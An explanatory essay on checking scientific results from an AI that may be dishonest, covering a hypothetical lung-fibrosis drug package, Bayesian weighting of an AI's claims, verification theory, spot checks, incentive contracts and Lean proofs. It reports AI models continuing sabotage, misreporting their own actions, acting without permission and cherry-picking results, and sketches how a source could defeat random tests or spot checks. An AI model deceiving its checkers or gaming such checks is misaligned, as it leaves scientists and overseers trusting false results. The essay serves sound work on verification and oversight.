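# Checking scientific results from an AI that may be dishonest

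## What it means to check a result without trusting its source

Checking a scientific result without trusting its source means accepting or rejecting it on grounds that would hold even if the source were trying to mislead. Scientists sometimes do this already, as when a referee checks a derivation line by line and doesn't need to know whether its author is honest. In other cases they rely on trust, such as when they assume that a colleague actually ran the experiment described in the methods section.

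Checking results without trusting their source has become more urgent because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce more proofs, drug proposals and data analyses than people can examine. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Biology and medicine have no equivalent of Lean. Results in those fields combine materials, numbers, code and statements about what happened in a laboratory, and a checker can examine some of these much more easily than others.

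### A drug for lung fibrosis

Lung fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs. Cells called fibroblasts lay down too much collagen, the tissue stiffens, and breathing becomes harder. Suppose that an AI system, asked to find a treatment, hands over the following package:

- a compound, in the form of a chemical structure and a recipe for making it;
- a claimed mechanism, namely that the compound blocks an enzyme which fibroblasts need in order to produce collagen;
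- assay data (an assay is a standardised laboratory measurement), here a spreadsheet of 240 wells of human lung cells, in which treated cells made 40% less collagen than untreated ones;
- the analysis code that turned the spreadsheet into the figure of 40%;
- a plan for a clinical trial in 300 patients.

The source is the AI system, and the checker is the person, laboratory or program that decides whether to accept the result. The package is hypothetical, and the checker depends on the source much more for some of its parts than for others.

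| Part | What the checker can test directly | What rests on the AI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Make it from the recipe, confirm its structure, give it to fresh cells | That the AI's own experiments used this same compound |
| Mechanism | Remove the enzyme from cells and see whether the compound stops having an effect | That the AI looked for other explanations |
| Assay data | Search for impossible values and contradictions | That the 240 wells existed, and that there were no others |
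| Analysis code | Read it and run it again | That the AI did not try ten other analyses first |
| Trial plan | Recalculate the number of patients; ask lung specialists about the outcome measure | The expected benefit, where the plan takes it from the assay data |

The middle column lists things the checker can redo. The right-hand column mostly covers what happened, in what order, and what the AI left out. Provenance, the documented history of where data and samples came from and who handled them, can settle some of these questions, but only if someone other than the AI kept the records, because records written by the AI would also have to be taken on trust.

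The checker can ignore some of a result's history. If an independent laboratory makes the compound and collagen falls by 40% in fresh cells, it hardly matters whether the original 240 wells existed. But if nobody repeats the assay and the trial's planners take the dose from the spreadsheet, the existence of those wells matters a great deal.

### Error, fabrication and sabotage

An honest error is a wrong result from a procedure meant to produce the right one. For example, an AI might report the wrong dose because somebody swapped the label on a plate of cells. Such errors come from outside the model. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), an essay on generative AI in science, distinguishes them from hallucinations, which the model itself introduces. Under this distinction, a model that repeats a mislabelled item from its training data has made an error but has not hallucinated.

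Hallucination produces invented details, such as a reference to a paper on the enzyme that nobody wrote, or a plausible value in place of a missing measurement. The computational biologist Thomas Burger uses curve fitting to explain why this happens in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (2026). Training a model resembles fitting a curve through more data points than the curve has free parameters, so the data determine the curve. Generating something new resembles fitting a curve with fewer constraints than free parameters, so many different curves pass through the same points and differ in between. An invented detail therefore satisfies all the constraints and goes wrong where there is little to compare it with. Burger adds that experts should not expect to tell a slightly hallucinated molecular profile from a real but odd one by looking.

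Fabrication is reporting data or experiments that never existed. The spreadsheet would be a fabrication if there were no wells. An invented value becomes a fabrication once the source presents it as a measurement, whatever the motive. A checker with 240 false rows has much the same problem whether the model was filling a gap or trying to deceive.

An AI can mislead by leaving out results, even if everything it reports is true. Suppose a compound has no effect, and the AI tests it in twelve independent assays, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the AI reports one positive assay and omits the other eleven, the reported data are real but aren't good evidence that the compound works.

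Sabotage is deliberately making a result wrong, harmful or useless while it appears sound. It can work through any of the faults above. It can also make something good look bad, for example through a trial plan that sets the dose so low that a good drug fails. Whether an AI system can literally intend anything is a hard philosophical question, but the checker doesn't need to answer it. The practical difference is that a saboteur's faults occur where the checks are weakest, whereas honest errors occur regardless of the checks. A method that catches 95% of ordinary mistakes may therefore catch far fewer deliberate ones, and only experiments with planted flaws can show how many.

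### Claim, artefact and verdict

Even when the checker has something concrete to examine, it may be the wrong thing. Eigner and colleagues distinguish three objects in every act of checking. The claim is what the source states in ordinary scientific language. The artefact is what somebody runs or examines, such as a formal proof, a script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

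The claim in the fibrosis package is that the compound lowers collagen production in human lung fibroblasts by 40%. The artefact is the script and the spreadsheet. The verdict might be a p-value of 0.003, meaning that if the compound did nothing, about three in every thousand such experiments would show a difference at least this large by chance.

Well-tested software closes the gap between artefact and verdict, so 0.003 is the correct answer for that script and those numbers, but it doesn't close the gap between claim and artefact. If the script silently drops the plates on which the compound failed, the p-value is still correct, but for a different set of plates from the one in the claim. The match between claim and artefact is called fidelity. For a statistical claim, Eigner and colleagues require that the population, the test, the error rate and the correction for multiple comparisons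 all agree with what the source stated. They propose an audit to establish this, which fits most naturally in machine-checked mathematics.

Eigner and colleagues reject asking several AI systems whether the script matches the claim, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. They also mention a case from software engineering in which researchers made the tests in a standard programming benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the AI-written programs that had counted as correct failed. Those programs had satisfied the artefact, the old tests, without doing what the task required.

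The scheme works better for mathematics than for biology. Once a formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant and the computer accepts the proof, the result is established. With the fibrosis data, fidelity could be perfect and the p-value correct even if nobody had run the experiment. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a statistics package establishes something about "the data and model given", and they list empirical claims that need validation against data among the claims that no tool in their framework covers.

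### An idea to test, or a piece of evidence

Much therefore depends on how the checker uses the AI's output. Burger, who works on omics (the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules), sorts ten uses of generative AI by what would happen if nobody noticed a hallucination in the output.

In one family of uses the output is an idea that somebody will test afterwards. A model screens thousands of molecules and proposes a few, and the laboratory then puts those few through the same validation as before. A hallucination here yields a fanciful hypothesis. Burger compares the damage to that of following a weak student's hunch: the investigator loses time and money, but no false finding results. In another family the output replaces measurements and goes straight into the analysis. An undetected hallucination can then become a false discovery, since nothing stands between it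 and the conclusion. (Burger's remaining uses concern the development of software for biologists, where the risk is more remote.)

The fibrosis compound is an idea in this sense, while the 240 rows are evidence. A checker who discards the rows and treats the whole package as an idea removes most of the danger of a false discovery, but must then repeat the assay.

This distinction is harder to apply in practice than it sounds. Burger told ScienceAlert that the usual problem is real data that a generative step has distorted somewhere between the raw signal and the biological conclusion. For example, a program that sharpens microscope images of collagen fibres might add fibres that don't exist, even though the experiment and the cells were real. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of AI methods for mapping gene activity in tissue, likewise calls for independent validation of generated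 signals before anyone interprets them as discoveries.

Burger does accept some generated data as evidence. *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), from the French research agency CEA, where Burger works, illustrates the reasoning. Adding artificial patients to the disease group of a study is highly risky, because any hallucination gives a false picture of the disease. Adding them to the healthy control group is safer, because hallucinations make that group more varied, which makes it harder to find a difference that is not there.

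This argument holds for hallucinations but not for a dishonest source, because it requires the faults in the control group to be undirected. Burger does state the assumption that the data are not obviously biased, but a source that chose its faults could supply healthy patients who differ from the sick ones in a way that suits its aims. The protection in the first family of uses is also incomplete against such a source. Laboratory tests will expose a bad compound that the AI recommends, but they will not reveal a good one that it left off the list, because nobody tests it.

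### What the AI's word is worth

Suppose the checker tests nothing and has only the AI's statement that the compound works. How much that statement should change the checker's confidence depends on how often the AI would say the same thing about a compound that does not work.

If 50 of 1,000 candidate compounds would work, the prior probability that any one of them works (the probability before the AI reports anything) is 5%. Suppose the AI reports "works" for 90% of the compounds that work and 10% of those that don't. It then endorses 45 compounds that work and 95 that don't. Since 45 of its 140 endorsements are right, an endorsement raises the probability from 5% to about 32%.

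Consider 1,000 compounds, of which 50 work. A source that reports "works" 90% of the time, regardless of the truth, endorses 45 good compounds and 855 bad ones. Only 5% of the compounds it endorses work, the same share as in the full set, so the checker learns nothing from its endorsements.

The checker usually doesn't know which kind of source supplied the result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is the informative kind and a 20% chance that it is the indiscriminate kind. Both kinds endorse the 45 good compounds, and the expected number of endorsed bad compounds is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 855 = 247. The probability that an endorsed compound is good is then 45 out of 292, or about 15%, which means that a 20% chance of an indiscriminate source removes more than half of the gain that an informative source would provide.

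The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P("works" | it works) / P("works" | it does not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. It is 9 for the informative source, 1 for the indiscriminate one and about 3.5 for the mixture. It does not include how convincing the report looks. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same ratio to generative AI and concludes that higher resolution and greater fluency add no evidence, and that a system grading its own output cannot raise the limit on what a single result can show. If the AI could write an equally elegant account of the enzyme for a useless compound, the elegance should not affect the checker's judgment at all.

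Asking the AI again helps little. Even if the informative kind of source makes fresh, independent mistakes each time, a long run of "works" rules out only an honest slip, not the 20% chance that the answers are uninformative. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot rise above 1/0.2 = 5, and the probability stays below 21% however many times the AI is asked. One positive test from an outside laboratory raises the probability from 15% to about 62%, provided the laboratory has the same 90% and 10% rates as the informative source and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

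### Why honesty is not assumed in 2026

Nobody has measured the 20%, and it surely varies with the model and the task. There is evidence that it should not be zero.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models would sabotage research. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) addresses the risk that an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company could undermine the company's safety work and so make later models more dangerous. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for four Anthropic models across 297 scenarios. None of the four began sabotage unprompted. The institute also started the models partway through tasks where the earlier steps already amounted to sabotage, and recorded how often they actively continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus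 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued and the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user differed from its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know what causes this discrepancy.

These figures come from a situation that may never arise in ordinary use, where a model is partway through sabotage that somebody else started. UK AISI points out that it could arise when several models work on one project. The reassuring result is also uncertain, because all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to. The tests involved AI safety research, so how far the results apply to drug discovery is a guess.

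The second piece of evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but cancelled in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. It was also more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.

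That last fault is the relevant one for the fibrosis package, because most of the right-hand column of the table consists of statements about the source's own actions, such as "I ran the assay in 240 wells and this is all of the data." The episode shows that a developer's tests can catch the problem, and suggests that the predecessor had the same fault to a lesser degree. Neither the institute nor OpenAI reported a model falsifying a drug result, but the case for withholding trust requires only a chance of dishonesty large enough to matter in the calculation above.

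### Judging the output and judging the process

A checker can examine the result itself or the process that produced it. Output evaluation includes remaking a compound or rerunning code. Process evaluation includes examining how the developer trained the AI, how the AI has performed on questions with known answers, and its logs or internal workings. Most practical judgements combine the two, much as a hospital relies on both trials of a medicine and inspections of the factory that makes it.

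Process evaluation takes little work per result, but it assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not the checker can mark the answer. If the AI has correctly classified 200 compounds whose effects were already known, the checker may be inclined to believe its classification of a 201st whose effects are unknown. A dishonest AI that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. UK AISI reports this weakness in its own results, and it is the main reason to rely more on checking the output when honesty is in doubt.

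Output evaluation can miss how results were selected. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an examination by Luo and colleagues of two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which run a research project from idea to finished paper. Luo and colleagues found that the systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. Anyone who read only the final paper could easily miss these faults, and finding them required the logs and code from the whole run. Mo therefore wants research tools to record every action of an AI agent automatically. Automatic recording matters because if the agent could edit the log, relying on the log would mean trusting the agent.

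It may seem unfair to hold an AI system to a stricter standard than human scientists, since science has managed without fully trusting them either. Scientists make mistakes, report only the experiments that worked, and sometimes fabricate results, and nobody can read their neurons to check whether they are honest. When a large 2015 project, which Mo cites, repeated psychology studies, only 36% gave a statistically significant result.

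Mo replies that science accepts opaque human reasoning because social mechanisms support it. Scientists lose their reputations if they give unreliable accounts and face exclusion if they commit misconduct. Colleagues can also question them and expect the consequences of being wrong to constrain their answers. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers under questioning may not reflect how it reached the result. This does not matter when the result can be justified in another way. In Mo's example, a knot theory collaboration with the AI company DeepMind, neural networks picked out patterns and mathematicians then proved theorems about them, which made the networks' opacity irrelevant.

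The reply is right about the individual agent, but it passes somewhat too quickly over the institutions around it. AI developers have reputations, and concern for reputation arguably led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. That pressure acts on whole models, though, so it gives no particular reason to believe what a model reports about a single compound. The replication figure also shows that much unreliable human work survives despite reputation and sanctions, presumably mostly through error and selection rather than fraud. The objection may therefore be better read as a case for checking human results more strictly. A dishonest tendency in a widely used model would also turn up in every laboratory that relies on it, whereas a dishonest chemist spoils only their own papers.

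Mo also proposes that each paper name a human responsible for verifying each AI contribution. A person's career would then again be at stake if the result were wrong, but naming that person does not by itself give them a way to find out whether the 240 wells existed.

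## What theory says a checker can establish

Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can verify claims from a far more powerful source that may lie. Their theorems specify how much work or data the checker needs and how likely it is to accept a false claim. The guarantees hold against any source, including one that knows the checker's method in advance.

### Certificates and random tests

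A certificate is extra material that lets a checker confirm a result quickly without trusting whoever produced it. If a source states that 8,051 is not a prime number, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate, because the checker can multiply them. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors takes far longer than multiplying them.

Sometimes the checker needs no extra material, only a few random numbers. Suppose the source multiplies two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and hands over a matrix C as the product. With 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary way of redoing this takes a billion multiplications. A test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds takes far fewer:

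1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to get a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

One round takes about three million multiplications. A correct C always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time. If C is wrong, the table of errors D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The test can miss the error only if row i of D times r is zero. With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes that row's total by the value of the nonzero entry, so at most one of the two outcomes gives zero.

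Each further round with fresh coin tosses halves the chance of accepting a wrong product. After 20 rounds that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the rounds together take about 6% of the work of redoing the multiplication. The bound doesn't depend on where C came from, so it is the same for a programming bug and for a single entry changed by a saboteur.

### Is checking easier than producing?

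In a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the idea, suggested by examples like these, that checking is generally easier than producing. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from looking only at NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition.

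Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

One commenter replied that a checker can reject hard cases. It is difficult to confirm that a pile of sand is more than six inches tall if it measures 6.0000001 inches, but the checker can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, the checker can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Others objected that the source in the example had not supplied a proof. Another commenter thought semiprimes, the products of two primes, were a better example, because multiplying two primes is easy but recognising a semiprime from the number alone requires factoring it. Even then, whoever made the number knows the two primes and could supply them as a certificate.

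Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from the adversary. A checker's method has to work on any case it is given, and a dishonest source will search for one that looks obvious but isn't. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every fault.

The first commenter accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything, but argued that a second AI could hunt for the flaw. People can usually recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, the commenter said, and in a contest where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, the tricks seemed fairly easy for laypeople to recognise after an explanation. Another participant was not persuaded, because repairing one flaw after another never establishes that none remain.

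The point about certificates is convincing where the source can back a claim with something checkable, but it does not help with the AI's statement that it ran no assays beyond the 240 wells in the fibrosis package. No document the AI attached could prove this, and a second AI could not point to an unreported assay that left no trace.

### Questioning a stronger source

A certificate is a single message, but in an interactive proof the checker (the "verifier") also questions the source (the "prover"), often using coin tosses that the source cannot see. The usual illustration has a colour-blind checker and a source who claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the source can always answer correctly, but otherwise the source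 has to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. A long run of correct answers therefore convinces the checker that the colours differ, even though the checker cannot see the difference. Coded laboratory panels rely on the same idea.

A checker with limited computing power can verify a great deal by questioning the source of an answer. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE, which roughly means that a checker with limited time can confirm any answer that a computer could find with a limited amount of memory, however long the search took. The source in that theorem may need unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum removed this requirement for many computations in 2008. Jin (2024) explains in lecture slides that an honest source in the 2008 protocol needs only a feasible amount of computing,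 and that the checker's time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input.

These protocols verify a computation on an input that both sides already have, so they cannot distinguish an invented fibrosis spreadsheet from a real one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) raises the same problem for a company that trains a model for a client. Such a protocol can confirm that the company ran the training as promised, but it cannot detect skewed training data. To detect that, the checker needs some data of their own.

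### Checking a rule learned from data

How much data the checker needs depends on the claim. Suppose the AI has analysed thousands of patients and proposes a rule that predicts from a blood marker who will respond to the fibrosis drug. It claims that the rule is close to the best of its type:

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(h) is the share of patients whom the proposed rule h misclassifies, L(H) is the lowest share that any rule in the class H could achieve, and ε is a small margin. Goldwasser and colleagues require that a protocol give an honest source a high probability of getting a good rule accepted, and give any source, however powerful, only a small probability of getting a bad rule accepted.

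The left-hand side is easy to estimate. The checker tries the rule on 400 new patients, and if the rule fails on 60, its error rate is about 15%, give or take three or four percentage points. The number of patients needed does not depend on how complicated the rules in H are. If the checker already knows that a nearly perfect rule exists, this test is enough. Otherwise 15% might be excellent or poor, and finding out which seems to require searching through all the other rules.

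The source can spare the checker this search by providing what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. For example, the rules might have the form "the patient responds if the marker is above t". The source reports that 15% of all patients respond although their marker is below 40, and that another 15% do not respond although theirs is above 60. A threshold below 40 misclassifies all of these non-responders, and a threshold of 40 or higher misclassifies all of these responders. Every threshold therefore misclassifies at least 15% of patients. The checker only has to confirm the two percentages in a modest sample, and a source that misstates them will probably fail this check.

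Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate thresholds. Learning such a rule takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, whereas checking one takes a number roughly proportional to √d. With 10,000 thresholds, checking takes about a hundredth as many samples as learning, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is looser, though, because the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error, plus ε. They also construct a class of rules for which the checker needs about as many samples as the learner, so checking does not always take less data than learning.

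Another of their protocols uses questions with known answers. Some rules are hard to learn from random cases but much easier if the investigator can choose which cases to measure. The checker asks the source to make those measurements, but includes a random subset of cases whose answers the checker already has. The source cannot tell which these are, so it risks exposure whenever it lies.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such methods could verify certain kinds of scientific study with less new data than a full replication would need. They say that most causes of the replication crisis lie outside their work. The rules covered so far are also much simpler than a modern neural network.

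### Checking a description of a population

Some claims describe a population without predicting anything. For example, the AI might have sequenced immune cells from scarred lungs and report that 50,000 of a million possible receptor variants occur there. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) gives two typical claims, the number of categories that occur and the entropy, which measures how evenly the data are spread across them. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parties in such a check as a "data-poor verifier" and a data-rich prover determined to convince it.

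A checker working alone needs about N/log N samples to estimate either quantity, where N is the number of possible categories. In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) showed how an untrusted source can reduce this to about √N, with only two messages between the parties. However, an honest source could take an impractically long time to construct the proof. Their follow-up, *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced the source's work to roughly N steps. The method covers only properties that don't change when the categories are renamed. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), Herman and Rothblum have since gone beyond this restriction, which makes the work more relevant to machine learning.

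For a million possible variants, the checker's own samples come to roughly the following, leaving out constant factors and some logarithmic ones.

| Claim | Checker alone | With an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| How many variants occur, or their entropy | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| The variants are close to evenly spread | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| The variants are far from evenly spread | 72,000 | A fixed number, however many variants are possible |

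The thousand samples needed to check for an even spread are unavoidable. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument, which is due to Chiesa and Gur. If the variants were perfectly even, the checker could work out an honest source's answers itself and wouldn't need the source. A protocol that used far fewer than √N samples would therefore give a test of evenness that used equally few and needed no source, and no such test exists. In a sample that small, hardly any variant appears twice, so perfectly even data look the same as data with half the variants missing.

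Canonne and colleagues consider the requirement unrealistic for many users, since someone who wants to buy a dataset would already have to own a large piece of it. They avoid it by checking a different claim, that the data are far from evenly spread, which takes only a fixed number of samples. This is useful to buyers, who rarely want evenly spread noise. The idea is similar to the game with the coloured balls, in that the checker can show the source either a real record or a randomly invented one and ask which it is. A source that knows the data can often tell the two apart when the data contain strong patterns, but no source can when the data are even.

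They prove a similar result for two sources that each hold one dataset, cannot communicate, and claim that their datasets differ. Checking a claim that scarred and healthy lungs differ may therefore take far less of the checker's own data than checking a claim that they are alike.

### Spot checks

The plainest use of samples is to pick records at random and compare them with the originals. If a fraction f of the records is false and the checker examines n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

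1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

because each check misses with probability 1 − f. Suppose the AI delivers 20,000 measurements from a trial and the checker compares 300 with the hospital files. If the AI has altered 1% of them, or 200 records, the checker finds one with 95% probability. If it has altered 0.05%, or 10 records, the probability falls to about 14%, and raising it back to 95% would take about 6,000 checks.

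Altering ten records can be enough to change a result, for example by turning deaths into survivals in a trial of 300 patients. A checker is more likely to catch such changes by concentrating on the records that the conclusion depends on. If ten of the 300 survival outcomes (3.3%) have been altered, checking 90 at random gives a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every false record they examine. If they recognise only half of them, the 95% in the first example drops to 78%. If the AI also wrote the hospital files, no number of comparisons with those files will help.

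### Making false claims unprofitable

Economists have approached the problem by studying incentives. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that sees only the trial data. There is an almost unlimited supply of useless ideas, so if submitting them is profitable, a regulator that occasionally approves one by accident could receive a very large number of them.

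Let C be the cost of a trial, R the company's reward for approval, and α the false-positive rate, which is the probability that a useless drug passes by chance. The expected profit from testing a useless drug is αR − C. This is negative when α is below C/R, so the company won't run the trial. For a $20 million trial and a $1 billion reward, the limit is 2%. Testing a useless drug would earn the company an average of $30 million at a false-positive rate of 5%, and lose it an average of $10 million at 1%.

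*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what happens when the limit is exceeded. A trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If companies submit 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. If the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, companies would no longer submit drugs they knew to be useless.

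A regulator can also learn about a drug from a company's willingness to pay for its trial. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, prove that if companies do not lose money on their trials overall, the share of approved drugs that are useless is at most αR/C, where α is the chance that a useless drug is approved, R is what the company earns from an approval, and C is the cost of the trial. Setting α to a quarter of C/R therefore keeps this share at or below 25%.

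The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally asked for two successful trials. Each has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so a useless drug passes both with a probability of 0.0625%. If the trials cost $50 million in total, submitting a useless drug pays only when approval is worth more than $80 billion. In February 2026, the agency made one trial the default (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). If that trial were the only requirement and the cost stayed the same, the break-even reward would fall to $2 billion. But the FDA will still require confirmatory evidence (Beaney, 2026, *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*), which should keep the real figure higher. The limit on the false-positive rate depends heavily on the cost of the trials and the reward for approval. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic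 theory of statistical testing*, puts it at around 15% for an average late-stage trial.

A company could try to improve its chance of a reward by watching the results come in and stopping at a lucky moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that remove this advantage. The contracts use a score for the evidence that starts at 1 and, for a useless drug, averages at most 1 no matter when the company stops. The chance that a useless drug's score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A $400 million reward for reaching 20 is therefore worth at most $20 million on average to the maker of a useless drug, so an entry cost of $20 million removes the expected profit.

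The deterrent works only if the party with private knowledge about the drug also pays for the trial. An AI system that proposes drugs bears no cost, so C is zero, and proposing a useless drug remains attractive to it at any false-positive rate above zero. A company usually pays for the trial, but if it believes assay data that the AI invented, it expects the drug to work and pays willingly. The trial still rejects most useless drugs, but its cost no longer discourages the AI from proposing them. If 1,000 useless drugs were tested at a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten would pass.

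If a source wants to do harm, R is the value it places on that harm, which a regulator cannot estimate. A stricter test helps a source that wants a good drug to fail, because good drugs are also less likely to pass it. A refundable deposit from the AI's developer would restore the cost and might lead the developer to test its models more carefully, but it would not change a model's goals.

The calculation also fails if the source tampers with the trial. Tetenov assumes credible data, and Bates and colleagues assume that the company takes no hidden action that affects the outcome. If the source can edit the results, a useless drug's chance of passing is no longer α and may be close to 100%.

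### What the theorems presuppose

All of these guarantees require a precisely stated claim. "C is the product of A and B" is precise, as is a claim about the error rate in a defined population. "The compound helps patients with lung fibrosis" becomes precise only when someone specifies the patients, the dose, the outcome and the length of follow-up. If the AI makes those choices, it can pick an outcome that nearly any compound would meet, and the checker will then confirm a claim that is true but of no medical interest.

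The checker also needs randomness that the source does not control. Suppose the source in Freivalds' test learns in advance that the coin tosses will put a 1 in positions 3 and 8. It can add 5 to an entry in the third column of C and subtract 5 from the entry in the eighth column of the same row. The two changes cancel in the test, and the wrong product passes. An AI agent with access to the computer that generates the random numbers might be able to do this in every round. It could defeat a spot check more simply, by altering only the records that the checker will not examine.

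To check claims about the world, the checker also needs samples that the source has not handled. A checker can test a matrix product using only coin tosses, but someone other than the AI must collect the √N samples in Herman and Rothblum's protocol from real lungs. Checking a Lean proof requires neither samples nor coin tosses, though the proof's formal statement must still match the source's claim.

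## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

An untrustworthy source matters less in mathematics than in any other field, because a complete proof contains everything a checker needs to confirm it. But a referee can spend months on a long proof and still miss a gap, including one the author put there on purpose. Proof assistants remove most of this difficulty by having a computer check every step.

### How a proof assistant works

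A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The number of steps makes this impractical by hand. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the program that mathematicians use most for the purpose. It works in three stages:

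1. The author, human or AI, writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language. The proof can call small helper programs that search for routine steps.
2. Lean's front end expands the proof into a complete record of its logical steps.
3. The kernel, a comparatively small program, goes through the record and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

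Only the kernel has to be correct, because it rejects any invalid step that the AI or a helper program produces. The record of steps therefore serves as a certificate.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a language like Lean by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Mathematicians call this automatic translation autoformalisation. It shifts the work of writing a formal proof to the AI that supplies the result, as a distrustful checker would want.

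### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Lean's official manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project blog, turned this caution into four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

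- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove that statement and not another one?
- Is the proof itself valid?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile the statement, which only has to be well formed, but it will not accept a proof of it. A mistake is more dangerous when it makes a hard theorem easy to prove, because Lean will then accept the proof.

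Someone who knows Lean can spot the zero in two lines of code, but other statements are much harder to read. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since an accidental error would probably have made the list wrong. That reasoning is weaker for a dishonest source, which could choose wrong definitions under which the theorem still holds.

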